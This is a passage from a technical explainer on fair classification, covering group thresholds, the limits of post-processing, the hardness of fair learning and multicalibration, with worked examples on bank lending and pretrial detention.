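η_a(x) > 1/2 + (2a − 1)t/(2p_a).

No rule with the same gap is more accurate than the rule above, which approves everyone for whom 2η_a(x) − 1 − t w(a) is positive and refuses everyone for whom it is negative. It therefore maximizes the sum of this quantity over the people approved. Any rule with the same gap has the same sum of the t w(a) terms, so it cannot have a larger sum of the 2η_a(x) − 1 terms, which measure accuracy.

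(In a corollary, Zeng and colleagues print the threshold for demographic parity without the 2 in the denominator, but keep the 2 when defining t. Their general formula includes it, as does the equivalent one in Sharma and colleagues.)

The magnitude of t is the rate at which accuracy falls as disparity is reduced. At t = 0, both groups have the ordinary threshold of 1/2. In the bank's example, the groups are of equal size and group 1 has the lower approval rate, so t must be negative. At t = −0.1, the thresholds are 0.6 for group 0 and 0.4 for group 1, and closing the gap by one more percentage point lowers accuracy by 0.1 points. The reductions approach reached the same solution, including the lottery for applicants exactly at the thresholds, with a surcharge of 0.2.

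When groups differ in size, the smaller group's threshold moves further. If group 1 made up 10% of applicants, a t of −0.05 would lower its threshold to 0.25 and raise group 0's only to 0.53. Each approval in a small group changes that group's rate more, so the bank can accept a greater expected loss on each one.

For equal opportunity, an approval affects the gap only if the applicant would repay, so the weight w is proportional to η_a(x) itself. The rule becomes

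η_a(x) × [1 − (2a − 1)t/(2p_{a,1})] > 1/2,

where p_{a,1} is the share of the population who belong to group a and repay. Demographic parity thus adds a constant to each group's threshold, whereas equal opportunity multiplies each group's scores by a constant. Equalized odds involves two prices, one for each error rate.

Each further reduction in disparity lowers accuracy by at least as much as the previous reduction of the same size, and usually by more. With a continuous score, the first decisions to change concern people whose probability of repaying is close to 1/2, so refusing them is almost as likely to be right as approving them. As the thresholds move apart, the bank must reverse decisions it was more confident about. Zeng and colleagues prove that the trade-off between errors and disparity is convex for every criterion of this linear kind. In a simulated population where they could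 calculate the best possible rules, the highest accuracy under equal opportunity was 75.7% with an allowed gap of 30 percentage points, 75.3% with 20, 74.5% with 10 and 73.1% with no gap allowed. The three successive ten-point reductions lowered accuracy by 0.4, 0.8 and 1.4 points.

If the bank is not allowed to use the protected attribute when making decisions, the premises no longer hold. Zeng and colleagues' method then produces the kind of attribute-blind rule described under in-processing, and the bank needs an estimate of group membership as well as a score.

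### Three routes to the same classifier

Zeng and colleagues show that an engineer can reach the best fair rule, which sets a threshold for each group, by changing the data, the training or the decisions. The formula does not specify which of these stages to use.

To change the data, the bank multiplies the number of repayers in group a by 1 − H_a and the number of defaulters by H_a, up to a common scale factor. It then trains an ordinary model and approves applicants whose score exceeds 1/2. To change the training, it keeps the original data but sets the cost of a bad loan in group a to H_a and the cost of refusing a repayer to 1 − H_a. To change the decisions, it trains an ordinary model on the original data and approves members of group a whose score exceeds H_a.

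Suppose H₁ is 0.4, and an applicant in group 1 has a 45% probability of repaying. An ordinary threshold of 1/2 would exclude this person.

| What the bank changes | Calculation for this applicant | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Probability becomes 0.45 × 0.6 / (0.45 × 0.6 + 0.55 × 0.4) = 55%, above 50% | Approve |
| Training costs | Approving costs 0.55 × 0.4 = 0.22, refusing costs 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.27 | Approve |
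| Threshold | 45% is above 40% | Approve |

All three calculations compare 0.45 × 0.6 with 0.55 × 0.4, or rearrange that comparison. They give the same decision for every applicant and every threshold.

Kamiran and Calders' reweighing sets its weights in advance, whereas Zeng and colleagues search for the value of t that produces the desired disparity. The signed disparity never rises as t increases, so they can find this value by repeatedly halving the range that contains it.

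They tested the three methods on the simulated population, using logistic regression and 10,000 training records. With a permitted demographic parity gap of ten percentage points, all three averaged a gap of 10.0 points. Accuracy was 73.5% for resampling and 73.6%, the theoretical maximum, for the other two. When the target was no gap, each method left an average gap of 1.3 points and achieved 72.2% accuracy, against a maximum of 72.7%. The population suited the methods well because its best rules were linear, so logistic regression could represent them.

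The theorem therefore shows that a second stage is sufficient, but not that pre-processing and in-processing are inferior. In the ideal case, the only advantage of post-processing is that the bank can search for t without retraining. Zeng and colleagues reduced this advantage by updating t during training. Outside the ideal case, the equivalence can fail, and correcting a model after training can give a much worse result than training it under a constraint.

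### The economists' version

The theorems above start with a fairness criterion and look for a way to meet it with the least loss of performance. Economists more often start with what a decision-maker values. In *Algorithmic Fairness*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) argue that a preference for fairness should not change how anyone estimates the prediction function, but can change how a decision-maker uses the predictions, for instance through different thresholds for different groups. They argue against efforts to make algorithms blind to race, which they consider misleading and potentially harmful. In an empirical example about college admissions, they find that including variables such as race can increase both equity and efficiency.

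The same four researchers set out a formal model in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020). A social planner can admit a limited share of the population to a programme, such as a job or a loan. The planner wants to maximise

Σ ψ_g θ(g, w) t(g, w) P(g, w),

summed over all groups g and characteristics w. Here θ is the expected outcome for a person of that kind, t is the probability of admitting them, and P is their share of the population. The weight ψ_g expresses how much the planner values a good outcome in group g. A planner with a preference for equity gives the disadvantaged group a higher weight.

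The solution is to rank everyone by ψ_g × θ and admit people from the top until the places run out. If the weight is 1.5 for group 1 and 1 for group 0, an applicant from group 1 with a 40% chance of repaying ranks equally with one from group 0 with a 60% chance. The weights change the thresholds but not the estimates of θ, a result Rambachan and colleagues call equity irrelevance. Intuitively, a planner never benefits from destroying information, because an accurate ranking within each group is useful whatever the planner thinks each group deserves.

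This model needs no definition of a fair classifier, but it leads to the same kind of rule as equal opportunity. In the bank's example, the formula for equal opportunity multiplies group 1's scores by 1.25 and group 0's by 0.83. The ratio of these multipliers is 1.5, so the ranking is the same as under the planner's weights above.

The result depends on the planner controlling both the prediction and the decision. But when a regulator supervises private firms, some of which may want to discriminate, Rambachan and colleagues conclude that the firms should be free to use any predictive characteristic only if they disclose their data, training procedure and decision rule.

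### The case against the constraint

The mathematics of group thresholds can also support an argument against fairness constraints. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, studied which defendants a court should detain before trial. Let p(x) be the probability that a defendant would commit a violent crime if released, and let c be the cost of detaining someone, measured in violent crimes prevented. A rule d(x), which gives the probability of detention, has the utility

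E[d(X)(p(X) − c)].

Without a fairness constraint, the best rule detains everyone whose risk is at least c, regardless of race. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that under demographic parity, or under equal false positive rates, the best rule uses a separate threshold for each race.

For demographic parity, the proof needs only the observation that the court should detain the riskiest people in each group. For equal false positive rates, it uses an exchange. Suppose a rule detains some low-risk members of a group while releasing some higher-risk members. The court could release those low-risk members and detain higher-risk ones instead, keeping constant the number of detainees who would not have committed a violent crime. Such people are rarer among higher-risk defendants, so the court can detain more people in total, and the increase consists entirely of people who would have committed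 a violent crime.

They also consider a non-oblivious criterion, equal detention rates among people with the same number of prior convictions. The best thresholds then depend on prior convictions as well as race. The risk estimate stays the same and only the second stage needs more information, so prediction and fairness can stay separate even when Hardt and colleagues' premises do not hold.

To measure how much these constraints worsen outcomes, Corbett-Davies and colleagues used records of 3,377 black and white defendants from Broward County, Florida. They trained their own risk model without race because adding it did not improve predictions. They then compared the constrained rules with a single threshold, setting every rule to detain 30% of defendants and averaging results over 100 random splits of the data into training and test sets.

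| Constraint | Detainees whom a single threshold would release | Estimated increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates, given prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

Because the number of detainees is fixed, jailing a lower-risk person means releasing a higher-risk one. But the single threshold detained 40% of black defendants and 18% of white ones. Among people who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it detained 32% of black defendants and 14% of white ones.

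Corbett-Davies and colleagues argue that such differences are poor evidence of unequal treatment. Detention and false positive rates are averages over everyone above the threshold, so they depend on how risk is distributed within each group. Two groups can have the same average risk and face the same threshold, yet have different false positive rates because one contains more people at the extremes. Under race-specific thresholds, courts could release a black defendant while detaining an equally risky white one, and such a rule would probably face the strictest standard of review in US courts.

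They suggest ways to reduce the harm while keeping a single threshold. A court could collect better data, raise the threshold for everyone, or replace jail with community supervision so that mistakes do less damage. But they write that it is "ultimately unclear what course of action is best".

This is an argument against imposing the constraint at any stage. If the risk estimates are optimal, group thresholds already satisfy it with the smallest loss of public safety, so imposing it through the data or the training could not reduce that loss. The finding that constraints lower utility follows partly from the definition of utility, which gives no value to equality between groups. Rambachan and colleagues' planner does value it, and for that planner group thresholds improve the outcome. Both papers support the same approach to prediction, but they maximise different objectives. The Broward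 County figures are useful under either objective because they estimate how much public safety the court would give up to satisfy the constraint.

The case for a single threshold also depends on scores being produced honestly and accurately, so prediction still needs to be examined when it is treated as a separate stage. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine an official who wants to release every white defendant. In both groups, 20% of defendants reoffend, and the official detains anyone with a risk above 30%. For black defendants, the official uses prior arrests and other details to produce scores of 10%, 20% and 40%. For white defendants, the official ignores these details and gives everyone a score of 20%. The scores are calibrated and the threshold is the same for all, but the only defendants detained are black. Negligence could have the same effect, for example if the available data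 describe one group in less detail.

### Who chose the target?

Another objection is that prediction is never value-free. Someone has to decide what Y stands for, and a perfectly accurate prediction of the wrong quantity can be unjust. The data in the Broward County study record arrests rather than crimes. If police patrol minority neighbourhoods more heavily, a black defendant is more likely to be arrested than a white defendant who commits the same offence, and the model will underestimate the white defendant's risk. Corbett-Davies and colleagues acknowledge this problem but argue that it is smaller for violent crime, citing evidence that the racial make-up of people arrested for violent offences is in line with victims' reports. However, choosing violent crime as the target was also a value judgement, and it had to be made before any training.

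Rambachan and colleagues reply by distinguishing the outcome of interest from the measured outcome. For example, an employer cares about productivity but has only performance reviews, which may be biased against women. They prove that a planner should use the reviews, however distorted, unless the planner believes they reveal nothing about productivity. With enough data, the planner can train an accurate predictor of the reviews in the ordinary way, convert its predictions into estimates of productivity, and then set the thresholds.

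Suppose the employer believes reviewers give good reviews to only half of productive women and to no unproductive women. A woman with a 30% chance of a good review then has a 60% chance of being productive. The employer can double women's scores after training, or halve their threshold, without altering the model.

This reply shows that a biased target does not by itself require a fairness constraint during training. But the employer must still make a value judgement at another stage, and the conversion requires knowledge that the training data cannot supply. The employer can learn from the reviews how characteristics relate to reviews, but not how reviews relate to productivity, so collecting more reviews would not test its beliefs about the bias. A single correction for all women is adequate only if the bias affects them equally. If reviewers mark down only mothers, doubling every woman's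 score would leave mothers ranked too low among women and overestimate other women's productivity. The theorem allows a conversion that varies with such characteristics, but the employer would have to know which ones matter. If it could measure productivity directly, it should do so and train a new model, which means changing the first stage for the sake of fairness.

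## When correcting a model afterwards gives a poor result

The theorem behind the two-stage pipeline assumes that the first stage produces a Bayes-optimal score. Without one, post-processing can fail even when a good fair classifier exists. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) constructs a population in which correcting the most accurate classifier for equalized odds makes it useless.

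### A classifier that keeps only the group label

Suppose half of a bank's applicants would repay. The bank knows each applicant's group A and one feature X, whether they have a steady job, and both take the value 0 or 1. The group label matches the outcome for 90% of people, and the feature matches it for 80%. A and X are independent given the outcome, so among repayers, steady jobs are equally common in both groups, and the same is true among defaulters. With 1,000 repayers and 1,000 defaulters, the applicants divide as follows.

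| Applicants | Repayers | Defaulters | Share who repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, X = 1 | 720 | 20 | 97.3% |
| Group 1, X = 0 | 180 | 80 | 69.2% |
| Group 0, X = 1 | 80 | 180 | 30.8% |
| Group 0, X = 0 | 20 | 720 | 2.7% |

The classifier with the fewest errors approves an applicant whenever repayment is more likely than default. It therefore approves everyone in group 1 and refuses everyone in group 0, regardless of X. It is wrong about only 10% of applicants, but its true and false positive rates are both 100% in group 1 and 0% in group 0.

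A derived predictor can use only this decision and the group, which here are the same thing. It can only give each group a fixed chance of approval, and equalized odds requires that chance to be the same for both. Whatever the chance is, half the decisions will be wrong. A bank that approved everyone with X = 1 would also satisfy equalized odds, with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups, but its error rate would be only 20%.

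The gap can be even wider. In the general version, the group label is wrong for a share ε of people and the feature X is wrong for a share 2ε, where ε is any number below 1/4. As ε shrinks, the rule based on X becomes almost perfect, while the corrected classifier is still no better than a coin toss.

### Keeping the score

The bank can avoid this problem by correcting its score instead of its decisions. The Bayes-optimal score takes the values 0.973, 0.692, 0.308 and 0.027, which are the shares in the table. If the bank sets a threshold of 0.8 for group 1 and 0.2 for group 0, it approves exactly the people with X = 1. It needs no lottery because the two groups have the same ROC curve. No rule that satisfies equalized odds makes fewer errors.

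The first counterexample therefore shows that rounding a score to a decision too early can make the corrected model perform poorly. The choice of loss can have the same effect. Squared error makes a model estimate probabilities, and Woodworth and colleagues note that the optimality result extends to other strictly convex losses. It does not extend to the hinge loss, which support vector machines use. With outcomes and predictions on a scale from −1 to 1, the predictor that minimises hinge loss here outputs −1 for group 0 and 1 for group 1. This output looks like a score but again contains only the group label. After correction, its hinge loss is 1, compared with 0.4 for predicting X.

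Tang and Zhang (2022), in *Attainability and Optimality*, prove that post-processing a yes-or-no classifier is equivalent to in-processing under equalized odds with an additional restriction. Among people in the same group who received the same original decision, the new rule must approve repayers and defaulters at the same rate. In-processing does not have this restriction, so it can never do worse with the same loss. In the example, the original classifier approved everyone in group 1, but the rule based on X violates the restriction by approving 80% of the group's repayers and only 20% of its defaulters.

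The additional restriction helps to explain why Tang and Zhang describe their result as complementary to Hardt and colleagues' theorem. When the bank corrects a score, the restriction applies to people in the same group with the same score. If the score is Bayes-optimal, the features add no information about repayment beyond the score, so every rule already meets the restriction.

Tang and Zhang's comparison assumes unlimited data and an exact solution to the constrained training problem. It also assumes that the family of models can express the corrected rule, but an attribute-blind logistic regression, for example, generally cannot reproduce a separate threshold for each group. In their tests on real datasets, post-processing violated equalized odds less than the other methods, although it did not have the lowest error.

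### When training discards the useful feature

The second counterexample is harder to answer because here the bank keeps its score. The population is the same, but the bank wants a simple linear scorecard with only one input. To minimise squared error, it chooses the group label and gives everyone in group 1 a score of 0.9 and everyone in group 0 a 0.1. The squared error is 0.09, compared with 0.16 for the best scorecard based on X.

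The score is perfectly calibrated because it equals each group's repayment rate, 90% for group 1 and 10% for group 0. But everyone in a group has the same score, so no threshold can separate the likely repayers from the rest of their group. The best correction under equalized odds gives everyone a score of 0.5, for a squared error of 0.25. Training under that constraint would have selected X.

Woodworth and colleagues show that the same thing can happen when a model may use both inputs but has a limit on the total size of its weights. Many standard methods impose such a limit to prevent overfitting, so the problem can also arise in models with more than one input.

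The failure comes from the limit on the model, which the bank may be able to relax. In this population, an unrestricted linear model with both inputs reproduces the four Bayes-optimal scores exactly. Fitting a separate one-input scorecard for each group would also work, because A is constant within a group and X is the only useful input left. Either change repairs the first stage without a fairness constraint. Removing A from the inputs would work too, unless the data contained a close substitute for it. If a postcode almost always revealed the group, for example, the scorecard would select the postcode instead.

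Woodworth and colleagues conclude that, in general, fairness has to be part of training. Their second example supports this for restricted models, but their first supports it only if the bank has discarded its score or trained with an unsuitable loss function. Both examples also rely on base rates of 90% and 10%, and tests on real data would be needed to show how often similar losses occur.

### Constraining first, then correcting

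The remedy that Woodworth and colleagues propose keeps the second stage but changes the first. The bank divides its records into two halves and proceeds in two steps:

1. On the first half, find the classifier with the fewest errors among those whose true and false positive rates differ between groups by less than a small tolerance.
2. On the second half, adjust that classifier's decisions by post-processing to reduce the remaining gap.

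Lemma 4 in their paper explains why the first step helps. If a yes-or-no classifier has an equalized odds gap of at most α, then correcting it to satisfy equalized odds exactly raises its error rate by at most α. This is because, if the classifier does no worse than chance in either group, post-processing can give both groups the higher of their two false positive rates and the lower of their two true positive rates, and no rate has to change by more than α. In the failed example the gap was 100 percentage points, so the lemma did not limit the loss of accuracy. A model already within two percentage points of equalized odds would lose at most two points of accuracy.

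The second step is necessary because a constraint that holds on the training records may fail on new ones. Theorem 2 gives an extreme case. One classifier in the family is exactly fair but makes some errors in every group. The others make fewer errors overall, but all their errors are on people in one group who have the same outcome. If there are enough of these unfair classifiers, at least one is likely to make no errors on the training records by luck. It then appears perfectly accurate and perfectly fair, so constrained training selects it.

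With probability at least 1/2, the true gap of the selected classifier is at least

3 log((N − 1)/5) / (4nP),

where N is the number of classifiers in the family, n is the number of training records, and P is the share of the population in the smallest of the four combinations of group and outcome. For a million classifiers, 1,000 records and a P of 5%, this is about 18 percentage points. More flexible families therefore carry a greater risk, although this lower bound shrinks quickly as the number of records grows.

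Post-processing is much less exposed to this risk because it fits only four probabilities, and it does so on fresh records. Theorem 1 gives the guarantee for the whole procedure. Except with a small probability δ,

error ≤ (error of any exactly fair classifier in the family) + C₁ √((V + log(1/δ))/(nP))

gap ≤ C₂ √(log(1/δ)/(nP)).

Here C₁ and C₂ are constants, and V is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a family of classifiers is. V affects the error but not the gap, so a bank that uses a more flexible model needs more data to make it accurate but not to make it fair.

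The smallest combination of group and outcome limits what the bank can achieve. This is true even of checking a finished classifier. According to Lemma 1, a simple test can distinguish an exactly fair classifier from one with a gap of at least α if it has more than

16 log(32/δ) / (α²P)

records. For a gap of ten points, a P of 5% and 95% reliability, this is about 207,000. It is a worst-case figure, and a smaller sample will often be enough. But halving the gap to be detected always quadruples the figure, and collecting more records from rare combinations lowers it. Woodworth and colleagues prove that, apart from constants, their procedure needs no more data to limit the gap than this test needs to detect it.

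The guarantee ensures only that the corrected model is about as accurate as the best exactly fair classifier in the family. Tang and Zhang show that a deterministic classifier can satisfy equalized odds only if the data meet restrictive conditions. The population in the counterexamples meets them because X is independent of A given the outcome. In other populations, the only exactly fair classifiers in the family may be those that approve everybody or nobody, which would make the guarantee of little use.

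### Why the first step is hard to compute

Finding the binary classifier with the fewest errors is computationally intractable for most useful families of models, even without a fairness constraint. Ordinary training avoids this problem by minimising a convex loss instead. Woodworth and colleagues prove that, for linear models, using a convex loss no longer avoids the problem once equalized odds is required.

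Let L* be the lowest hinge loss of any linear score whose sign, used as the decision, satisfies equalized odds. Theorem 3 concerns the task of finding any function with a hinge loss of at most L* + ε and an equalized odds gap of at most α, where ε and α are both below 1/8. If refuting random K-XOR formulas is hard, no algorithm can always do this in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of features. (The theorem claims exponential time, but the proof establishes only that polynomial time is not enough.)

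The proof starts from a result in Daniely's *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (2015). Under the same assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably do noticeably better than guessing on some datasets, even when a linear classifier with very few errors exists. Woodworth and colleagues use such a dataset for group 1, which makes up a sixteenth of their population. Everyone in group 0 has one of two feature values, so that group is easy to classify. Without a fairness constraint, an algorithm could do well by classifying group 0 accurately and guessing for group 1. Equalized odds requires it to be nearly as accurate for group 1, so it must solve the hard problem.

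The theorem applies to any method that produces a decision rule, including ordinary training followed by group thresholds. No efficient method from any of the three families can therefore be guaranteed to come close to the best fair linear model in every population, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer post-processing. Good results are still possible on particular datasets, and several in-processing methods achieve them.

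### Does the assumption still hold?

A K-XOR formula is a list of constraints on n yes-or-no variables. Each constraint covers K of the variables and requires either an odd or an even number of them to be true. With many random constraints, no assignment satisfies many more than half of them. Refuting these random formulas means reliably distinguishing them from formulas in which some assignment satisfies nearly all the constraints. Daniely assumes that no polynomial-time algorithm can do this with about n^(c√K log K) constraints, for some constant c and every K. The best algorithms known at the time needed about n^(K/2) constraints, which is far more when K is large.

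Daniely's assumption still appears to stand in late 2026. In October, OpenAI announced that its models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that a different logic problem, 3-SAT, takes exponential time in the worst case, according to Science Official's *OpenAI Claims AI Disproved 30-Year-Old Computer Science Assumption* (2026). But Daniely's assumption is about random formulas and rules out only polynomial-time algorithms, so it can hold even if algorithms are found that are faster than exponential but slower than polynomial.

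Bangachev (2026), in *A Short Note on Algorithms For The Noisy k-XOR Problem*, improves an algorithm for a related detection task, but only where the share of corrupted constraints shrinks towards zero as n grows. He describes refutation as significantly harder, and cites evidence that no comparably fast algorithm can do it with fewer than about n^(K/2) constraints. This evidence comes from limits on sum-of-squares algorithms, a powerful class. *The Kikuchi Hierarchy is Sharp for kXOR* (2026) adds limits for another restricted class, but neither set of limits is proved for all algorithms.

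Evidence from sum-of-squares has also become somewhat less persuasive. *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (Kothari, Lin and Manohar, 2026) gives an algorithm that refutes systems whose constraints may each involve many variables, and it does so faster than sum-of-squares can. The algorithm still takes far longer than polynomial time, and sum-of-squares still gives the best known methods for constraints on only a few variables.

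Progress on the prediction problem itself has not removed the obstacle either. *Efficient Proper Agnostic Learning of Halfspaces* (Neeman, 2026) gives a much faster way to find a nearly optimal linear classifier, but only if every combination of feature values is equally common and the algorithm can ask for the label of any combination. Daniely's result, however, concerns arbitrary populations.

### A criterion for which correction is enough

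Woodworth and colleagues respond to the hardness result by weakening the criterion. They propose equalized correlations, which requires a score R to satisfy

cov(R, A) × var(Y) = cov(R, Y) × cov(Y, A).

Any correlation between the score and the group must be explained by the score's correlation with the outcome. For linear models, this is a single linear constraint, so training is easy again.

More surprisingly, separate stages lose nothing under this criterion. The bank can fit an ordinary least-squares score R̂ and then subtract a multiple of

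A − R̂ × cov(Y, A)/var(Y),

with all variables measured from their averages. The result is the best linear score that satisfies equalized correlations, even if the true relationship between features and outcome is not linear. In the example, the correction removes the contribution of A and leaves 0.6X + 0.2, the best score based on X alone. However, the model must be free to use every input, so the single-input scorecard still fails. The criterion is also weaker than equalized odds in general. The two are equivalent for linear scores if the features, group and outcome jointly follow a normal distribution, which a yes-or-no outcome cannot do.

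### Two populations that no test can tell apart

Some limits on post-processing come from the fairness criterion, and changing the training does not remove them. The two imaginary populations described earlier, one with financial activity as the feature and the other wealth, are an example.

Hardt and colleagues make the two cases match exactly by letting A (group) and Y (repayment) take the values −1 and 1. In the first population, 88% of group 1 and 12% of group −1 repay, and financial activity F equals Y plus normally distributed noise. The optimal score is F + A, and the best score under equalized odds is F. In the second population, a person with wealth W repays with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2W)), regardless of group. The optimal score is W, and the best score under equalized odds is W − A.

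Two applicants, one from each group, both have an optimal score of 0.5 and a 73% chance of repaying. The fair score is −0.5 for the applicant from group 1 and 1.5 for the one from group −1, so at a threshold of zero the first is refused and the second is approved. In the first population, the applicant from group 1 has a weaker financial record and received the same optimal score only because of group membership. In the second population, the two applicants are equally wealthy, and group membership is the only reason for treating them differently.

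No test based on scores, outcomes and groups can distinguish these cases, and seeing the features does not help much. An analyst with data on both wealth and financial activity could find that W = F + A for everyone, which is consistent with either explanation. Choosing between them requires knowing what causes people to repay. Training under equalized odds has the same limitation because it would produce the same decisions as post-processing. Hardt and colleagues therefore recommend treating a violation of their criteria as a reason to investigate, not as proof of unfairness.

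### When group thresholds are not the best rule

Predictive parity, which requires the same PPV in every group, creates a different difficulty. Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022), in *Fair Bayes-Optimal Classifiers Under Predictive Parity*, prove that group thresholds are the best way to satisfy it if the groups are not too different. The groups are similar enough if, at the threshold c that the bank would use without a fairness constraint, the lowest group PPV is at least as high as the highest group base rate. This always holds if no group's base rate exceeds c. A lender that needs an 86% chance of repayment can therefore use group thresholds if no more than 86% of any group would repay.

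If the condition fails, the most accurate rule may reject the best applicants in a group. Suppose group 0 has 100 applicants, 80 with a score of 0.9 and 20 with a score of 0.7. Group 1 has 2,000 applicants, of whom 400 score 0.9, 400 score 0.7 and 1,200 score 0.2. With a common threshold of 0.5, the bank approves all of group 0, with a PPV of 86%, and the top 800 applicants in group 1, with a PPV of 80%.

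| | Best group thresholds | Most accurate fair rule |
|---|---|---|
| Approved in group 0 | All 100 | 20 of the 80 with 0.9, all 20 with 0.7 |
| Approved in group 1 | All 400 with 0.9, 100 of the 400 with 0.7 | All 800 with 0.9 or 0.7 |
| PPV in both groups | 86% | 80% |
| Expected correct decisions lost | 120 | 48 |

Group 0's PPV is 86% even if the bank approves everyone, so no threshold can bring it lower. To match that PPV in group 1, the bank would have to refuse 300 creditworthy people. The bank loses less accuracy by refusing 60 of the strongest applicants in group 0 while approving all the weaker ones. Zeng and colleagues call this within-group unfairness and recommend choosing another criterion when their condition fails.

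This case is an exception to the use of thresholds, but prediction and fairness can still be handled separately, because the rule in the right-hand column uses only the score, the group and chance. Training a model with the same objective under predictive parity would favour refusing the best applicants in group 0 just as strongly.

### Conditions for separating the two stages

Apart from sampling error, imposing fairness after training loses nothing if the premises of Hardt and colleagues' theorem hold: neither the fairness criterion nor the costs depend on the features, the decision rule may use the protected attribute and randomization, and the score is Bayes-optimal. The last premise can be relaxed, because the score only needs to rank people within each group in the same order as the Bayes-optimal score, with ties only where that score also has ties.

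The score's exact values matter less than how it ranks people, because the bank can choose new thresholds to suit any scale. Hardt and colleagues also proved, in their near-optimality theorem, that small departures from the ideal score do limited damage. The bank still needs fresh records to set the rule, with enough people in every combination of group and outcome.

Ranking is the hardest condition to meet, and calibration does not guarantee it. The bank can check whether the score violates this condition by training a more flexible model, or a separate model for each group, and comparing ROC curves within each group on new data. A clear improvement in any group means that the original score leaves out information that a fair rule could use. If the bank cannot deploy the better model, it has good reason to include the fairness constraint in training and correct any remaining unfairness afterwards.

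## Training one score to serve many fairness rules

No bank can learn the Bayes-optimal score exactly, but the redrawing proof uses it only to ensure that no fair rule can pick out better risks among people with the same group and score. To match only the fair rules in some class H, such as all small decision trees, a bank needs a score that meets a weaker condition. For each rule in H, among people with the same score, those the rule would approve must repay at the rate the score predicts. A bank can learn such a score from data.

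### Calibration in overlapping groups

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, introduced the general form of this requirement, which they call multicalibration. It starts from a collection C of groups, which may overlap and need not involve a protected attribute. For instance, C could contain every group that some combination of four attributes defines. A score R is α-multicalibrated on C if

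|P(Y = 1 | R = v, person in S) − v| ≤ α

for every group S in C and every score v. The definition ignores up to a share α of each group, because nobody can measure repayment rates reliably among a handful of people.

We again suppose that the bank's model overlooked home ownership, and we look at the 500 applicants in group 0 whom it gave a score of 0.6 or 0.4.

| Score | All | Share who repay | Homeowners | Share who repay | Tenants | Share who repay |
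|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 300 | 60% | 200 | 70% | 100 | 40% |
| 0.4 | 200 | 40% | 50 | 70% | 150 | 30% |

The score is calibrated for group 0 as a whole, but it is too low for every homeowner and too high for many tenants. With a threshold of 0.5, the bank turns away 50 homeowners, 35 of whom would repay, and lends to 100 tenants, 60 of whom default.

### Shifting scores until none is wrong

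Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' algorithm looks for a group in C whose members with a given score repay at a rate more than α away from it. It adds the difference to those people's scores and searches again. If C contains group 0 and its homeowners, the algorithm could proceed like this:

| People shifted | Old score | New score | Fall in total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 homeowners | 0.6 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
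| The other 100 people with 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 4.0 |
| 50 homeowners | 0.4 | 0.7 | 4.5 |
| The other 250 people with 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.34 | 0.9 |

Homeowners now score 0.7 and tenants 0.34, which are their actual repayment rates. A threshold of 0.5 gives the right decision for 68% of the 500 applicants, up from 60%.

The algorithm stops because every shift reduces the total squared error by the number of people affected times the square of the shift. If α is 0.1 and the algorithm ignores sets smaller than 1% of the population, each shift lowers the mean squared error by at least 0.0001. A score that starts at 1/2 for everyone has a mean squared error of 0.25, so there can be at most 2,500 shifts. One correction can spoil an earlier one, but the algorithm can't cycle because the total error falls with every shift.

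For the same reason, multicalibration barely reduces accuracy. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that a bank can start from any existing model and obtain a multicalibrated score whose mean squared error is at most 6α higher than the original model's.

A multicalibrated score can still be much cruder than the Bayes-optimal one. The tenants who began with scores of 0.6 and 0.4 repay at rates of 40% and 30%, but they end up with the same score because no group in C separates them.

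The search is the slow part, because the algorithm cannot check every group if C contains billions of them. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that this search is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, which means finding a rule that predicts labels somewhat better than chance whenever some rule in C predicts them well. For linear rules, an efficient solution would contradict Daniely's hardness result. The obstacle that Woodworth and colleagues found in constrained training therefore remains, although ordinary learning algorithms often succeed at the search on real data.

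### One score for many losses

An omnipredictor is a score that a decision-maker can adjust afterwards to suit any loss function in a family L, and still do about as well as the best model in H for that loss. Formally, for every loss ℓ in L,

E[ℓ(Y, k(R))] ≤ min over h in H of E[ℓ(Y, h(X))] + ε,

where k(v) is the decision with the lowest expected loss for someone who repays with probability v. If the relative costs of the two kinds of mistake change, the bank only has to move its threshold, for example from 6/7 to 1/2, without retraining.

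Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues introduced omnipredictors in 2022 and proved that multicalibration on H is enough for all convex losses that change at a limited rate. The reasoning is simple when both kinds of mistake count equally. Suppose a rival model in H approves n people with score v. Multicalibration means that a share v of them repay, so approving them gives n(2v − 1) more correct decisions than refusing them. If v is above 1/2, approving everybody with that score gains at least as many. If v is below 1/2, the rival's approvals reduce the number of correct decisions, and refusing everybody avoids this. A threshold on the score therefore does at least as well as the rival at every score.

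### Adding fairness constraints afterwards

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues saw multicalibration partly as an alternative to equal error rates. One of their examples is a genetic test for Tay–Sachs disease, which is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews. They argue that the test should be accurate for everyone, even if it produces more false positives among Ashkenazi patients. But they accept that past discrimination can justify equalising error rates, and suggest applying Hardt and colleagues' correction to a multicalibrated score.

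Globus-Harris, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness*, worked out what this would require, including for people who belong to several protected groups at once. Their main example limits differences in false positive rates. For every group g, the decisions must satisfy

w_g |FPR_g − FPR| ≤ γ,

where FPR is the rate for the whole population, γ is the tolerance and w_g is the share of the population who belong to g and would default.

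With k overlapping groups, such as women, immigrants and people over 60, there can be 2^k combinations of memberships. Giving each combination its own threshold would mean setting 1,024 thresholds for ten groups. Globus-Harris and colleagues prove that the best rule needs only one price λ_g per group. If β_g is group g's share of all defaulters, a person's total surcharge is

s = Σ λ_g (m_g − β_g), summed over all groups,

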